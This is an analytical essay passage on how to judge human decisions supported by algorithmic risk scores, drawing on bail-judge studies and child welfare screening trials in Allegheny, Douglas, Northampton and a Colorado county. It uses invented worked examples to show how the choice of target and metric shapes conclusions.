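Researchers can assume less about a judge's goals if they can show that no plausible goal explains the judge's decisions. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) provides a statistical test for this. The test allows for almost any preferences and for private information, such as a defendant's manner in court. If no such preferences, combined with accurate beliefs about risk, could have produced the judge's decisions, the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

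Rambachan (2022), an earlier version of the paper, tests each judge separately, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues compared the combined decisions of all judges with one model. According to Rambachan, to interpret the differences as mistakes, they had to assume that judges had the same preferences and the same kind of private information, and that these preferences did not vary with the defendant's characteristics. Leniency towards young defendants would violate the last assumption.

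The test still needs two assumptions. The researcher must specify some characteristics that affect a judge's estimate of risk but not the judge's preferences. Otherwise, one could explain any decision by saying the judge prefers to release that kind of defendant. The researcher must also assume limits on how jailed defendants could have behaved if released. Without those limits, one could always say the judge knew they would all have missed court.

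Take defendants of the same race, and assume that a record of missed court dates matters to the judge only as a sign of risk. Let *τ* be the highest chance of missing court that the judge will accept. The judge releases people below *τ* and jails people above it, so accurate beliefs imply

failure rate among those released ≤ *τ* ≤ failure rate among those jailed

This must hold even when the released defendants have worse records than the jailed ones. The judge may know reassuring facts about the people released, but if so, their failure rate should be low.

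Nobody can observe how often jailed defendants would have missed court if released, but New York's judges receive cases more or less at random, so other judges' decisions can put an upper limit on that rate. In an invented example, a strict judge sees 100 defendants with no previous missed court dates, releases 80 and jails 20. Of the 80 released, 20 miss court. A more lenient judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 95, of whom 20 miss court. Even if the other five would all have missed court, the total would be only 25 in 100. The same limit applies to the strict judge's defendants, and 20 of those released missed court, so at most five of the 20 jailed, or 25%, would have done so.

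Suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants with several missed court dates, and 40% of them fail to appear. Under the rule, *τ* would have to be at least 40% and at most 25%, which is impossible. No single attitude to risk can explain both sets of decisions if the judge's beliefs are accurate.

Using data from 2008 to 2013, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting whether defendants will appear in court. These judges responded too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants. Rambachan simulated replacing their decisions with an algorithm's and judged the results by a weighted average of missed court appearances and detentions. Replacing decisions only at the extremes of risk did at least as well as the judges, and up to 20% better, in the worst case that the data allowed.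 Replacing all of their decisions could make the worst case up to 25% worse, depending on the weights. After the test identifies a mistake, someone still has to decide how bad each kind of error is before choosing a remedy.

When a judge fails the test, the researcher's assumptions may be wrong. If people have missed court before, a judge might jail them for breaking that earlier promise, whatever their current risk. Their record would then affect the judge's preferences as well as the estimate of risk, and what looks like a prediction mistake could reflect a different goal.

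Passing the test does not show that a judge predicts well, because the data may be too weak to reveal mistakes. It also does not show that the judge's goals are acceptable. Some versions of the test allow preferences to vary with race, so a judge who estimates risk accurately but treats Black defendants more harshly out of prejudice could pass.

The test would be harder to use at a child welfare hotline. Allegheny supervisors sometimes give complex cases to experienced screeners, so an analyst could not safely use one screener's decisions to estimate limits on what might have happened in another's cases. The analyst would also need to find family records that matter to screeners only as signs of a future removal. Many screeners are trying to judge whether a child is safe now, and a screener who judged that perfectly could still fail a test based on removals.

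## How performance measures decide whose objective counts

Suppose a hotline receives 100 referrals and, unusually, someone later learns both whether each child was in immediate danger on the day of the call and whether a court removed the child within two years. A worker decides every case without seeing a score, and a tool separately recommends a decision. All the numbers are invented.

| Group | Children | Worker screens in | Tool flags |
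|---|---|---|---|
| In danger and later removed | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| In danger only | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Later removed only | 20 | 2 | 17 |
| Neither | 60 | 2 | 3 |

If the job is to investigate children in immediate danger, the worker is right 92% of the time, screening in 16 of the 20 endangered children and screening out 76 of the other 80. The tool is right 70% of the time, because it flags only 10 of the endangered children and 20 of the others.

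If the job is to investigate children whom a court will later remove, the two scores are reversed. The tool flags 26 of those 30 children and only four others, so it scores 92%. The worker screens in ten of the 30 and ten others, and scores 70%.

A manager with only the removal records would conclude that the worker makes almost four times as many mistakes as the tool. Real agencies are usually closer to that manager's position.

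### Accuracy and agreement

*Accuracy* is the share of decisions that match a label:

accuracy = (correct screen-ins + correct screen-outs) / all decisions

The people who choose the label a model predicts also choose its objective, as the developers and county leaders did in Allegheny County. The formula also gives equal weight to missing a child at risk and opening a needless investigation.

The *agreement rate* is the share of decisions that match the tool's recommendation, and the override rate is the share that do not. Suppose the worker's and the tool's choices overlap as much as possible in each row of the table. The tool still flags 17 children whom the worker screens out, and the worker screens in seven whom the tool does not flag. They disagree about 24 children in total, so the agreement rate is 76%.

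Managers can calculate how often workers agree with the tool on the day of the decisions, without waiting two years for outcomes, so the figure is convenient for monthly reviews like those in Allegheny County. But using it to judge performance assumes that the tool's recommendation is right. Managers who reward agreement are therefore rewarding workers for following the tool's target and the cut-off that leaders placed on its score. A worker who agreed with the tool 100% of the time would be right about immediate danger only 70% of the time.

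Override counts are more useful as a warning sign. A sudden rise could lead someone to discover a fault like the one that gave Allegheny screeners wrong scores until 2019.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Reliance* is how closely a person's decisions follow the tool's recommendations. Researchers usually call it under-reliance when someone rejects a correct recommendation, and over-reliance when someone follows an incorrect one.

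The tool flags 15 children whom the worker screens out and who are safe on the day of the call, but whom a court later removes. If performance is scored on removal, the tool was right about these children and the overrides are under-reliance, but if it is scored on immediate danger, the overrides were correct and following the tool would have been over-reliance. Across all 24 disagreements, the tool is right in 23 if the target is removal, and the worker is right in 23 if the target is immediate danger.

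Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition for another reason. People with a tool often do worse than the tool alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet when researchers look at the errors, most may come from following wrong recommendations, which counts as over-reliance. To avoid this contradiction, Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow the tool from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as

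*γ* = Pr(final decision = tool's recommendation | the tool's recommendation differs from the person's own)

Guo and colleagues compare *γ* with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Let *R* be the ideal decision-maker's score, *R_m* the best possible score at the person's actual reliance level, and *B* the person's actual score. Then *R* − *R_m* is the loss from following the tool too much or too little, and *R_m* − *B* is the loss from following it in the wrong cases. They divide both losses by the largest gain that combining the two sets of recommendations could bring. In the hotline example, that gain is one percentage point.

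Suppose the worker now sees the tool's recommendations and changes one decision, screening in one of the 15 safe children whom a court will later remove. Suppose also that an ideal decision-maker could tell from each case's details whether the worker or the tool was right, and so would score 93% on either target.

On immediate danger, the ideal decision-maker would follow the tool once. The worker also followed it once, so the level of reliance is right. But the worker followed it in the wrong case and scores 91%, and that choice accounts for the whole two-point loss. On removal, the ideal decision-maker would follow the tool 23 times. The worker scores 71%, the best possible score for following it once, so the whole 22-point loss comes from under-reliance.

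A manager who cared about immediate danger would help this worker tell cases apart, while one who cared about removal would press the worker to follow the tool more often.

### Complementarity

*Complementarity* means that a person and a tool together do better, on a stated measure, than either does alone. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) gives a formula for it, which in simplified form is

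*C* = *w*(team) − max{*w*(person), *w*(tool)}

Here *w* is the score on whatever the evaluator values. Allegheny's leaders want screeners to consider long-term risk as well as immediate safety, so they might use a combined target, under which an investigation is right if the child is in danger now or a court will later remove the child. Suppose the team investigates whenever either the worker or the tool would. Its accuracy on each target is as follows:

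| Target | Worker | Tool | Team | *C*, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger | 92% | 70% | 77% | −15 |
| Later removal | 70% | 92% | 85% | −7 |
| Either | 76% | 84% | 91% | +7 |

The team investigates the same 37 families in every row. Leaders who wanted screeners to weigh both kinds of risk could call the partnership a success. The worker could reply that it has made decisions about immediate danger much worse.

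The result also depends on what the team is compared with. The formula above uses whichever partner is better overall. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) distinguishes this from a stricter test, which uses whichever partner gave the better answer in each case. On the combined target, taking the better answer every time would give 92%, so the team is one point worse under the stricter test, compared with seven points better under the looser one. The looser test may be enough for an agency choosing between its staff and a tool, since the agency cannot know in advance which will be right about each family.

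*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that complementarity is a poor standard by itself. Researchers can calculate it only after the fact, using labels they accept as true, and it ignores the resources the interaction uses. A human-AI team can also do well on average while widening the gap in error rates between groups. A family in the group with more errors benefits little from the better average.

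### Putting a cost on each error

An agency can state how bad it considers each error instead of counting all errors equally. With *c_I* as the cost of a needless investigation and *c_II* as the cost of a missed child,

expected loss per case = (*c_I* × needless investigations + *c_II* × missed children) / all cases

If the measure is immediate danger, the worker alone investigates four families needlessly and misses four children. The team, which investigates whenever either partner would, makes 20 needless investigations and misses three children. If a missed child is three times as bad as a needless investigation, the total loss over the 100 cases is 16 for the worker and 29 for the team. If a missed child is 20 times as bad, the loss is 84 for the worker and 80 for the team, so the team is slightly better.

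In this example, stating how much weight each kind of error should get would not settle the disagreement about the target. The tool alone makes more errors of both kinds than the worker when the target is immediate danger, and fewer of both when the target is removal, so no weighting changes which of them does better on either target.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, also count the person's effort as a cost. In their model, a correct decision is worth 1, a mistake costs *β*, and solving a case oneself costs an extra *λ*. A person who would be right with probability *a* should accept the tool's recommendation if its confidence is at least

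*a* − *λ* / (1 + *β*)

If *a* = 1, *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, the threshold is 0.75. Someone who never makes mistakes should then accept a recommendation that has a 25% chance of being wrong, because deciding the case personally takes too much effort. At a hotline, this would mean risking a child's safety to save the worker's time. Raising *β* to 9 moves the threshold to 0.95, so whoever sets these values decides how much risk to children is acceptable in exchange for saving workers' time.

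Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the team's expected utility instead of accuracy. On hospital records used to predict deaths, a simple model's expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760, although its accuracy fell slightly. But the average of the rewards and penalties for its right and wrong decisions fell from 0.800 to 0.765. Expected utility also rises when a model becomes more confident in correct answers, so even a measure with stated penalties can reward something other than better decisions.

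*Triage Score* (2026) proposes a measure in which someone must choose values for what happened and for what would have happened under a different decision. An agency could use it to treat an injury that an investigation would have prevented as worse than one that would have happened anyway.

### What the experiments assumed

Guerdan and colleagues checked whether researchers had dealt with these problems in experiments on how people use predictions. They started from an earlier review of more than 100 studies published between 2018 and 2021, excluded those on language tasks, and added studies from 2022 and recent preprints. In 66 of the 72 studies that met their criteria, researchers treated the label as identical to the outcome of interest, gave the person and the model the same information, and assumed that the decision did not affect the outcome. None of these conditions holds at a child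 welfare hotline.

They do hold for some tasks. In one of the 66 studies, people counted jellybeans with help from a model. There was a true number of jellybeans, everyone was trying to find it, and no one's guess could change it.

Of the other six studies, two examined information the model lacked, two examined goals the label left out, one examined errors in the label, and one examined selection bias. None varied how much a decision affected the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues also found no experiment on how to distinguish justified doubts about a badly chosen target from a general aversion to algorithms.

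Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). For tasks in which people chose between fixed options, the figure was −0.27. But the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64).

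The results depended strongly on whether people or the AI did the task better. When people were better, the two together beat either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people sorted pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task may also be better at knowing when to trust the AI.

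Guerdan and colleagues' criticism does not invalidate these results. The species of a bird in a photograph does not depend on anyone's objective, so the choice of target is not a problem in that task. The two reviews also cover different sets of studies, so the 66-out-of-72 figure does not show how many of the pooled experiments had the same limitations.

The criticism does limit what an agency can conclude from the averages. Suppose managers at the invented hotline want to know whether adding a tool will help. The meta-analysis suggests a gain if they score decisions on immediate danger, where their staff are better than the tool, but a loss compared with using the tool alone if they score decisions on removal, where the tool is better. The results also varied widely between experiments, all of which predate today's models. Vaccaro and colleagues note that many of the experiments used a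 single measure of overall accuracy, which can hide rare but very harmful errors.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions with feedback, in which participants learned the correct answers. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in those conditions, by an estimated 0.34 on the same scale, though the 95% credible interval ran from −0.01 to 0.69. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its output; the estimates were 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. No study compared conditions that differed only in feedback, so something else may explain the difference.

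Feedback could help hotline screeners too, but it would also teach them to predict whichever outcome it reported. Screeners told only whether a court removed each child might get better at predicting removals but not at recognising danger.

Medical research often doesn't measure what patients ultimately want. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes. A more accurate scan reading, for example, helps a patient only if it leads to better care.

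### Can anyone show that a worker is wrong?

Screeners in Allegheny County were judging something different from what the AFST predicts, so Kawakami and colleagues concluded that it is hard to support any claim that either the screeners or the tool is more accurate. Comparing their accuracy risks scoring workers "on a task that they are not actually performing". Kawakami and colleagues also warn against generalising from experiments that give the model everything the person knows, since this may give the model an artificial advantage.

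An agency needs some common measure for judging its workers' decisions. Without one, agency leaders could argue, a careless or prejudiced worker could explain every bad result by claiming to have had a different objective. Nobody could ever show that the worker was wrong, and families would have no protection. This is a serious argument for having a common measure, but it doesn't establish that the measure has to be removal.

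An agency could hold workers to their own objective, as long as they state it before making decisions. One Allegheny supervisor would judge a screening decision by what happened in the next 90 days, and someone could check that. The worker in the invented example would still be criticized under this rule for missing four endangered children and investigating four safe ones.

The agency could also count the decisions that are wrong on both targets. The worker missed two of the ten children who were in danger and whom a court later removed, and investigated two families whose children were neither in danger nor later removed. The tool missed one such child and flagged three such families. Each therefore made four mistakes, whichever objective the agency adopts. This method can't assess decisions about the 30 children in the middle two rows of the table, where the targets conflict and somebody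 has to choose between them.

Some outcomes, such as a child's death from maltreatment, are so bad that no one at a hotline would defend them, whatever objective they favor. But such outcomes are too rare to use in assessing individual workers. A bad outcome also does not prove that the decision was unreasonable given what the screener knew.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) proposes that experiments address this last problem by comparing a person's choice with the best choice someone could have made from the same information, not just with what happened afterwards. Carrying an umbrella was a good decision if the forecast justified it, even if the day stayed dry.

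Under this standard, participants need to know the options, the possible outcomes and the scoring rule, and have enough information to work out how likely each outcome is. Hullman and colleagues applied it to 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, researchers had concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only ten of these 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment.

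The scoring rule matters because it can change which choice is best. In one of their examples, participants decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late. Not booking scores −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is late. If *p* is the chance of a delay, booking is better when

0.5(1 − *p*) − *p* > −0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.8*p*

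which means when *p* is below about 36%. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%. A participant who books a flight with a 40% chance of delay makes a mistake under the unequal scores and the right choice under the equal ones. Participants who do not know the rule have to guess, and researchers cannot then tell a poor decision from a good decision under a different guess.

Allegheny's hotline staff had a similar problem when managers reviewed their overrides without telling them how many were acceptable. An agency can fairly judge workers by its scoring rule if it announces the rule and gives them adequate information.

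The agency cannot use the standard to decide which rule to announce. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the same point about proper scoring rules, which give people the best expected score for reporting the probabilities they believe. Researchers can use them to evaluate forecasts for a stated purpose, but not to decide which purpose is appropriate.

### Newer measures

Researchers have recently proposed measures that solve some of the other problems. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) shows how to compare people's decisions with and without a tool even when some outcomes are missing. Suppose a court hides a risk score from judges in 100 randomly chosen cases and shows it in another 100. The judges release 60 defendants in each group. Police later rearrest 12 of the 60 in the group with hidden scores and nine of the 60 in the other group.

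Let *u* be the number in each group whom police would arrest again if the judges released everyone. Random assignment makes *u* about the same in both groups. Without scores, the judges wrongly release 12 people and needlessly detain (100 − *u*) − 48, for a total of 64 − *u* errors. With scores, they wrongly release nine and needlessly detain (100 − *u*) − 51, for a total of 58 − *u*. Nobody knows *u*, but the scores prevent six errors whatever *u* is. These are errors only by the standard of re-arrest, which would still count against a judge who was lenient because of a defendant's youth.

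Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, address changes in people's behaviour as they get used to a tool. They reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with this. They propose separating the *immediate effect* of using a tool for the first time from the *habituation effect*, which is the difference between regular and first-time use:

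overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

If a tool improves results by four points at first but regular users do six points worse than first-time users, the overall effect for regular users is a loss of two points. A short trial might find only the gain. Workers in Allegheny County described agreeing with the score more over time, and a measure of habituation could show whether this helped or harmed families. Wang and Baiocchi measure effects on the people the decisions concern, such as patients, instead of on agreement with the tool, but the evaluator still has to choose which outcome to measure.

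They also define a *skilling effect*, which compares people who lose a tool after regular use with people who never had it. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* illustrates why this matters with a hypothetical case in which people's scores with a tool fall from 90 to 85, while their scores without it fall from 80 to 70. The tool's apparent benefit grows from 10 points to 15, even though people do worse both with and without it. A manager who reported only the growing benefit would credit the tool for its users' loss of skill.

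Other proposals give users some control over the measure. In *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), a user lists the answers that seem possible and the AI returns a revised list, sometimes over several rounds. The user sets limits on how often the AI may drop a correct answer the user listed and how often it may fail to add one the user missed. The user can also decide what counts as having had the correct answer, such as listing it once or keeping it for two rounds. But the method assumes that each problem has one correct answer, which the system learns afterwards. A hotline screener could set these limits, but would first need to agree with the county on whether the correct answer refers to the child's safety that day or a later removal.

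*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) values an explanation of a model's output by how much it could improve a specified decision. It distinguishes the largest possible improvement, the part of that improvement that people do not already achieve, and the explanation's actual effect on their decisions. An explanation that helped screeners predict removals might have high value if the target was removal, but little or none if the target was immediate danger.

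*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) proposes measuring an AI system's usefulness as the change in a particular person's or group's ability to reach a goal, using several indicators instead of a single score. An evaluator at a hotline would therefore have to say whether the measure was for the screener, the department or the family. The measure for a screener might include how often they recognised immediate danger, while a parent's might include whether the family got help without a court removing the child.

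## What tools in use have changed, and by which measure

The best evidence on whether a risk score helps children comes from one of Colorado's largest counties. For 17 months from November 2020, the county's child welfare agency showed its screening teams a risk score for some families, chosen at random, and hid it for the others. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) then compared signs of harm to children in the two groups, using hospital records, which the agency does not control.

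### Hospital visits in Colorado

Vaithianathan's research centre built the tool. Like the AFST, it predicted removal, but it used no information from the new report. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. They could ignore the score, and no score triggered a default decision. Their notes include a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

The trial covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills assigned whole households to one group or the other, so a family stayed in its group when someone reported it again. They began counting hospital visits 30 days after the first report, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. They counted six kinds of visit: high-priority visits (such as emergencies), injuries, emergency visits that proper care might have prevented, drug or alcohol exposure, assault or self-harm, and diagnosed maltreatment.

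To combine these, they expressed each child's number of visits of kind *k* as a distance from the average in the group without scores:

*z_k* = (child's visits of kind *k* − average) / standard deviation

They averaged the six values for each child and put the result on the same scale to get a *harm index*. Each rare kind of visit, such as visits for diagnosed maltreatment, counts as much in the index as a common kind.

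The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large just under 5% of the time). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who did not. Visits for injuries fell by 21%, from 16.6 to 13.2 per 100 children, but this result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

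The size and certainty of the effect depend partly on how the visits are combined. Grimon and Mills had listed the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not this way of combining them. When they counted visits in any of the six categories, the drop was 13% and the evidence was weaker (p = 0.100). A technical fault allowed a check that supports the main result. For 11% of the children assigned to the group with scores, the teams tried to open the score and could not. Those children did about as well as the group without scores, as one would expect if the benefit came from the teams seeing the score.

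When teams had the score, they chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones. Among the children they investigated, the share with an injury that predated the investigation rose from 6% to 11%. Their notes also mentioned siblings and custody more often and used more words about time, such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of adding up a family's history, so they could pay more attention to how the new allegation fitted into it. Teams may also have considered whether another investigation would help, since the county had investigated 30% of the top-scoring children within the previous year.

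Of the outcomes in these evaluations, injuries found at the start of an investigation come closest to the screeners' objective, because they are evidence that a child was in danger around the time of the call. The hospital index comes closest to the children's interest in not being hurt, whatever the agency is trying to predict. Neither measure includes the burden an investigation places on a family. But the teams investigated about 30% of reports in both groups, so the gain did not come from investigating more families.

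The trial provides weaker evidence about inequality. Without the score, teams investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than other children. With the score, the rate for Black children was about 13 points lower, but the sample included only 170 Black children and the estimate is imprecise. Gaps in the harm index between richer and poorer children, and between ethnic groups, appeared to shrink by half or more, but these changes could be due to chance. Earlier drafts reported them as highly significant because of a problem with a statistical software command, which Grimon and Mills have since corrected.

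They also conclude that teams with the score did better than the tool would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because state law requires an investigation for some allegations and forbids it for others, whatever the score, so they simulated a county that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the tool. The real teams still did slightly better under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

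A mandatory screen-in rule like Allegheny County's would probably have added little in this county, because the teams had already found most of the endangered children it would catch when they had the score. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams had no score, but only about 0.1 above average when they had one.

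### Decisions in Douglas County and removals in Northampton County

Douglas County, Colorado, also tested its tool with random assignment, in the trial that produced the recordings of team meetings. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) describes the trial as an independent evaluation of how staff used the tool and how it affected their decisions. Those are the agency leaders' questions, and the trial turned out to be poorly suited to measuring whether children were better off.

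The difficulty came from the random assignment. The evaluators, Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, assigned the tool to particular teams on particular days, so a family could have a score for one report and not for another. If each team had an even chance of getting the tool, a family reported three times would have a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of at least one discussion with a score. The group that had never had such a discussion would therefore include few often-reported families, about whom the tool can provide the most information.

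Grimon and Mills report that discussions in the trial were slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but that the trial had too little statistical power to detect later effects on families, partly because of the pandemic. Shorter discussions save the agency money. The slight rise in investigations of high-risk cases is an improvement only if one already accepts that the score identifies the right families.

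A third randomised evaluation, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, measured removals. It covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which investigations needed closer scrutiny. When supervisors saw a risk score, more of the children at highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, but little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the evaluation found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

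Almost anyone would welcome the fall in later reports, although a child in foster care is out of sight of the neighbours and relatives who might otherwise have made a report. The rise in placements is harder to interpret. It suits an agency that wants to concentrate its strongest measures on the children at highest predicted risk, but a parent would count it as a loss unless the child was in serious danger. One Allegheny screener also thought the point of most investigations was to avoid a removal.

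Removals are also an awkward measure when the people who influence them can see the score, though Allegheny County's investigators cannot. A model that predicts removal will look more accurate if its high scores lead to more removals, even if it is no better at predicting danger.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Allegheny County introduced the AFST for all its screeners at once, so no comparable group of families went without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared 79,725 GPS reports from before and after the tool's arrival, covering 2010 to September 2019. They asked whether the gap between reports involving Black children and those involving only white children had changed. In its simplest form, their estimate is

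change in gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

Before the tool was introduced, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child. Afterward, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same score, it narrowed by 3.1 points, from 6.4. It narrowed most for scores of 18 to 20, by 6.0 points from about 9.2. Most of these reports fell under the mandatory screen-in rule, so Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the rule with much of the improvement. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the narrower gap among the highest scores seems to have lasted.

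The estimate assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. To test this for removals, the researchers used abuse reports as a comparison group, because the county must investigate them whatever the score. The racial gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.7 points more among the reports that the tool could affect than among the abuse reports. That difference was about half the original gap, but it was significant only at the 10% level.

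They also checked whether the smaller gap had made children less safe. They counted a miss when screeners closed a report and a child entered foster care within six months. Misses fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports involving white children, and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. Needless investigations, counted as those that led to no removal within six months, fell by about 4% for both groups overall but rose among reports with the highest scores, where the default applied. When counted instead as those that substantiated no allegation, needless investigations fell at every level of risk.

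These measures are closest to the objectives of the department and the tool's developers. The count of misses treats each removal as a sign of real maltreatment. Rittenhouse and colleagues accept that authorities sometimes remove children wrongly, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often they do. That defence is reasonable for comparisons between periods but weaker for comparisons between Black and white children, because the authorities may remove one group more readily at the same level of danger.

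Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, seem at first to contradict this account. They found that the AFST would have produced much larger racial gaps if the county had let it decide alone. They applied a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more to reports from August 2016 to May 2018. They then compared the results with screeners' actual decisions, both with the tool in that period and without it in the 19 months before.

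| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

Rittenhouse and colleagues compare screeners who have the tool with screeners who do not (the first two rows). The main finding of Cheng and colleagues comes from comparing screeners who have the tool with full automation (the last two rows). Both findings can be true, because a tool that would widen the gap by itself may still narrow it when screeners follow some of its scores and reject others.

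Each study has evidence of how this could happen. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap varied less between screeners after the tool was introduced, which suggests that the score restrained the screeners with the largest gaps. Cheng and colleagues found that workers discounted high scores they attributed to a family's long contact with public services. One caseworker wanted to close a report despite a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have been no use. Black families have more such contact on average, so discounting it narrows the gap even when the worker is not thinking about race.

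The 20-point figure depends on the hypothetical policy used. Cheng and colleagues tried several cut-offs between 10 and 20, and the tool's gap was second-largest at 15, though it was larger than the screeners' gap at every cut-off. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the exercise purely theoretical because the AFST was not designed to decide alone. But the exercise is relevant to the mandatory screen-in rule, which partly automates the decision. The researchers disagree about this rule. Cheng and colleagues warn that such rules may discourage useful disagreement with the tool, while Rittenhouse and colleagues find that the gap shrank most where the rule applied.

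They also differ on what caused the change. Cheng and colleagues thought it unclear whether the tool was responsible for the fall from 11.3 to 9 points, because the county and state had changed other policies around the same time. Rittenhouse and colleagues have data over a longer period and a better answer to this objection. Another policy could explain their results only if it had affected Black and white families differently, and mostly among reports with the highest scores.

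Cheng and colleagues chose investigation rates as their main measure to examine the tool's effect on families, for whom screening is often the first contact with the agency. Equal treatment matters to families, but the racial gap in those rates doesn't show how many families are investigated. In the table, the gap narrowed while the rate for Black children rose by more than nine points. Rittenhouse and colleagues' simplest comparison, which goes back to 2010 and counts reports instead of children, implies that the rate for Black families fell by about four points while the rate for white families hardly changed. The two sets of figures therefore point to opposite conclusions about whether the tool made Black families in Pittsburgh more likely to be investigated.

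### Following the score

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) also treat closer agreement between decisions and scores as a sign of success. They studied a large county in the western United States that began using a removal score in December 2021. For technical reasons, screening teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The researchers report that teams with the score screened in fewer low- and medium-risk reports, with no clear change for high-risk ones, and that the effect faded over time.

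The study's design does not justify much confidence in these results. The abstract describes a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived, but a later section explains that unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible. Teams screened in 48% of morning reports and 37% of afternoon ones, but comparing these rates directly is misleading because the meetings handled different mixes of cases. The estimates also conflict. In one table, teams that used the score screened in a larger share of reports than teams that did not, while in another they screened in a smaller share.

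The draft is more useful for its argument about what agencies should do when a tool has little effect. Haim and Vaithianathan write that a tool either changes nothing or needs a rule to enforce it, and suggest that agencies consider requiring written reasons for closing high-risk reports. They argue that the score may reflect more than a narrow forecast, because investigators and courts decide on removals after examining a family far more closely than a screening team can in 15 minutes.

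In the Colorado trial, children whose teams could see the tool's score had fewer hospital visits associated with maltreatment, even though the relationship between scores and investigations was almost flat both with and without the tool. An evaluator who measured only how closely teams followed the score would have found no benefit. The case for enforcement assumes that a tool has failed if people do not follow its scores, and the trial is evidence against that assumption.

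### One trial with several results

The Colorado trial would also have looked like a failure if Grimon and Mills had measured only removals, the outcome the tool predicts. They detected no effect on removals, but there may have been one, since the trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change. They also found no clear effect on the number of new reports. Reports from the police, which investigators often substantiate, fell by 12.5%, and reports from education staff rose by 7.6%, but either change could be due to chance.

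The same trial looks like a clear success when measured by public spending. Grimon and Mills estimate that about 20 fewer children suffered the most extreme harm. Maltreatment costs the public at least $62,500 per child, so this would save $1.25 million, while the tool cost about $280,000 to build and run for two years. They acknowledge that the real saving could be smaller because many of these children may already have been maltreated. A county treasurer might still find the estimated saving more persuasive than the harm index.

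None of these results measures what parents or children had said they wanted. A parent might care whether the visit was justified, how the investigator treated the family and whether any help followed, but hospital and agency records contain little about the first two. The results reflect workers' aims only slightly better. Cheng and colleagues calculated that the AFST alone would have been right 51.0% of the time, compared with 46.5% for screeners using it, but they counted a decision to investigate as right only if a removal or a prompt new report followed. They consider it an open question whether the AFST alone or the screeners using it would do better at what the screeners were trying to do.

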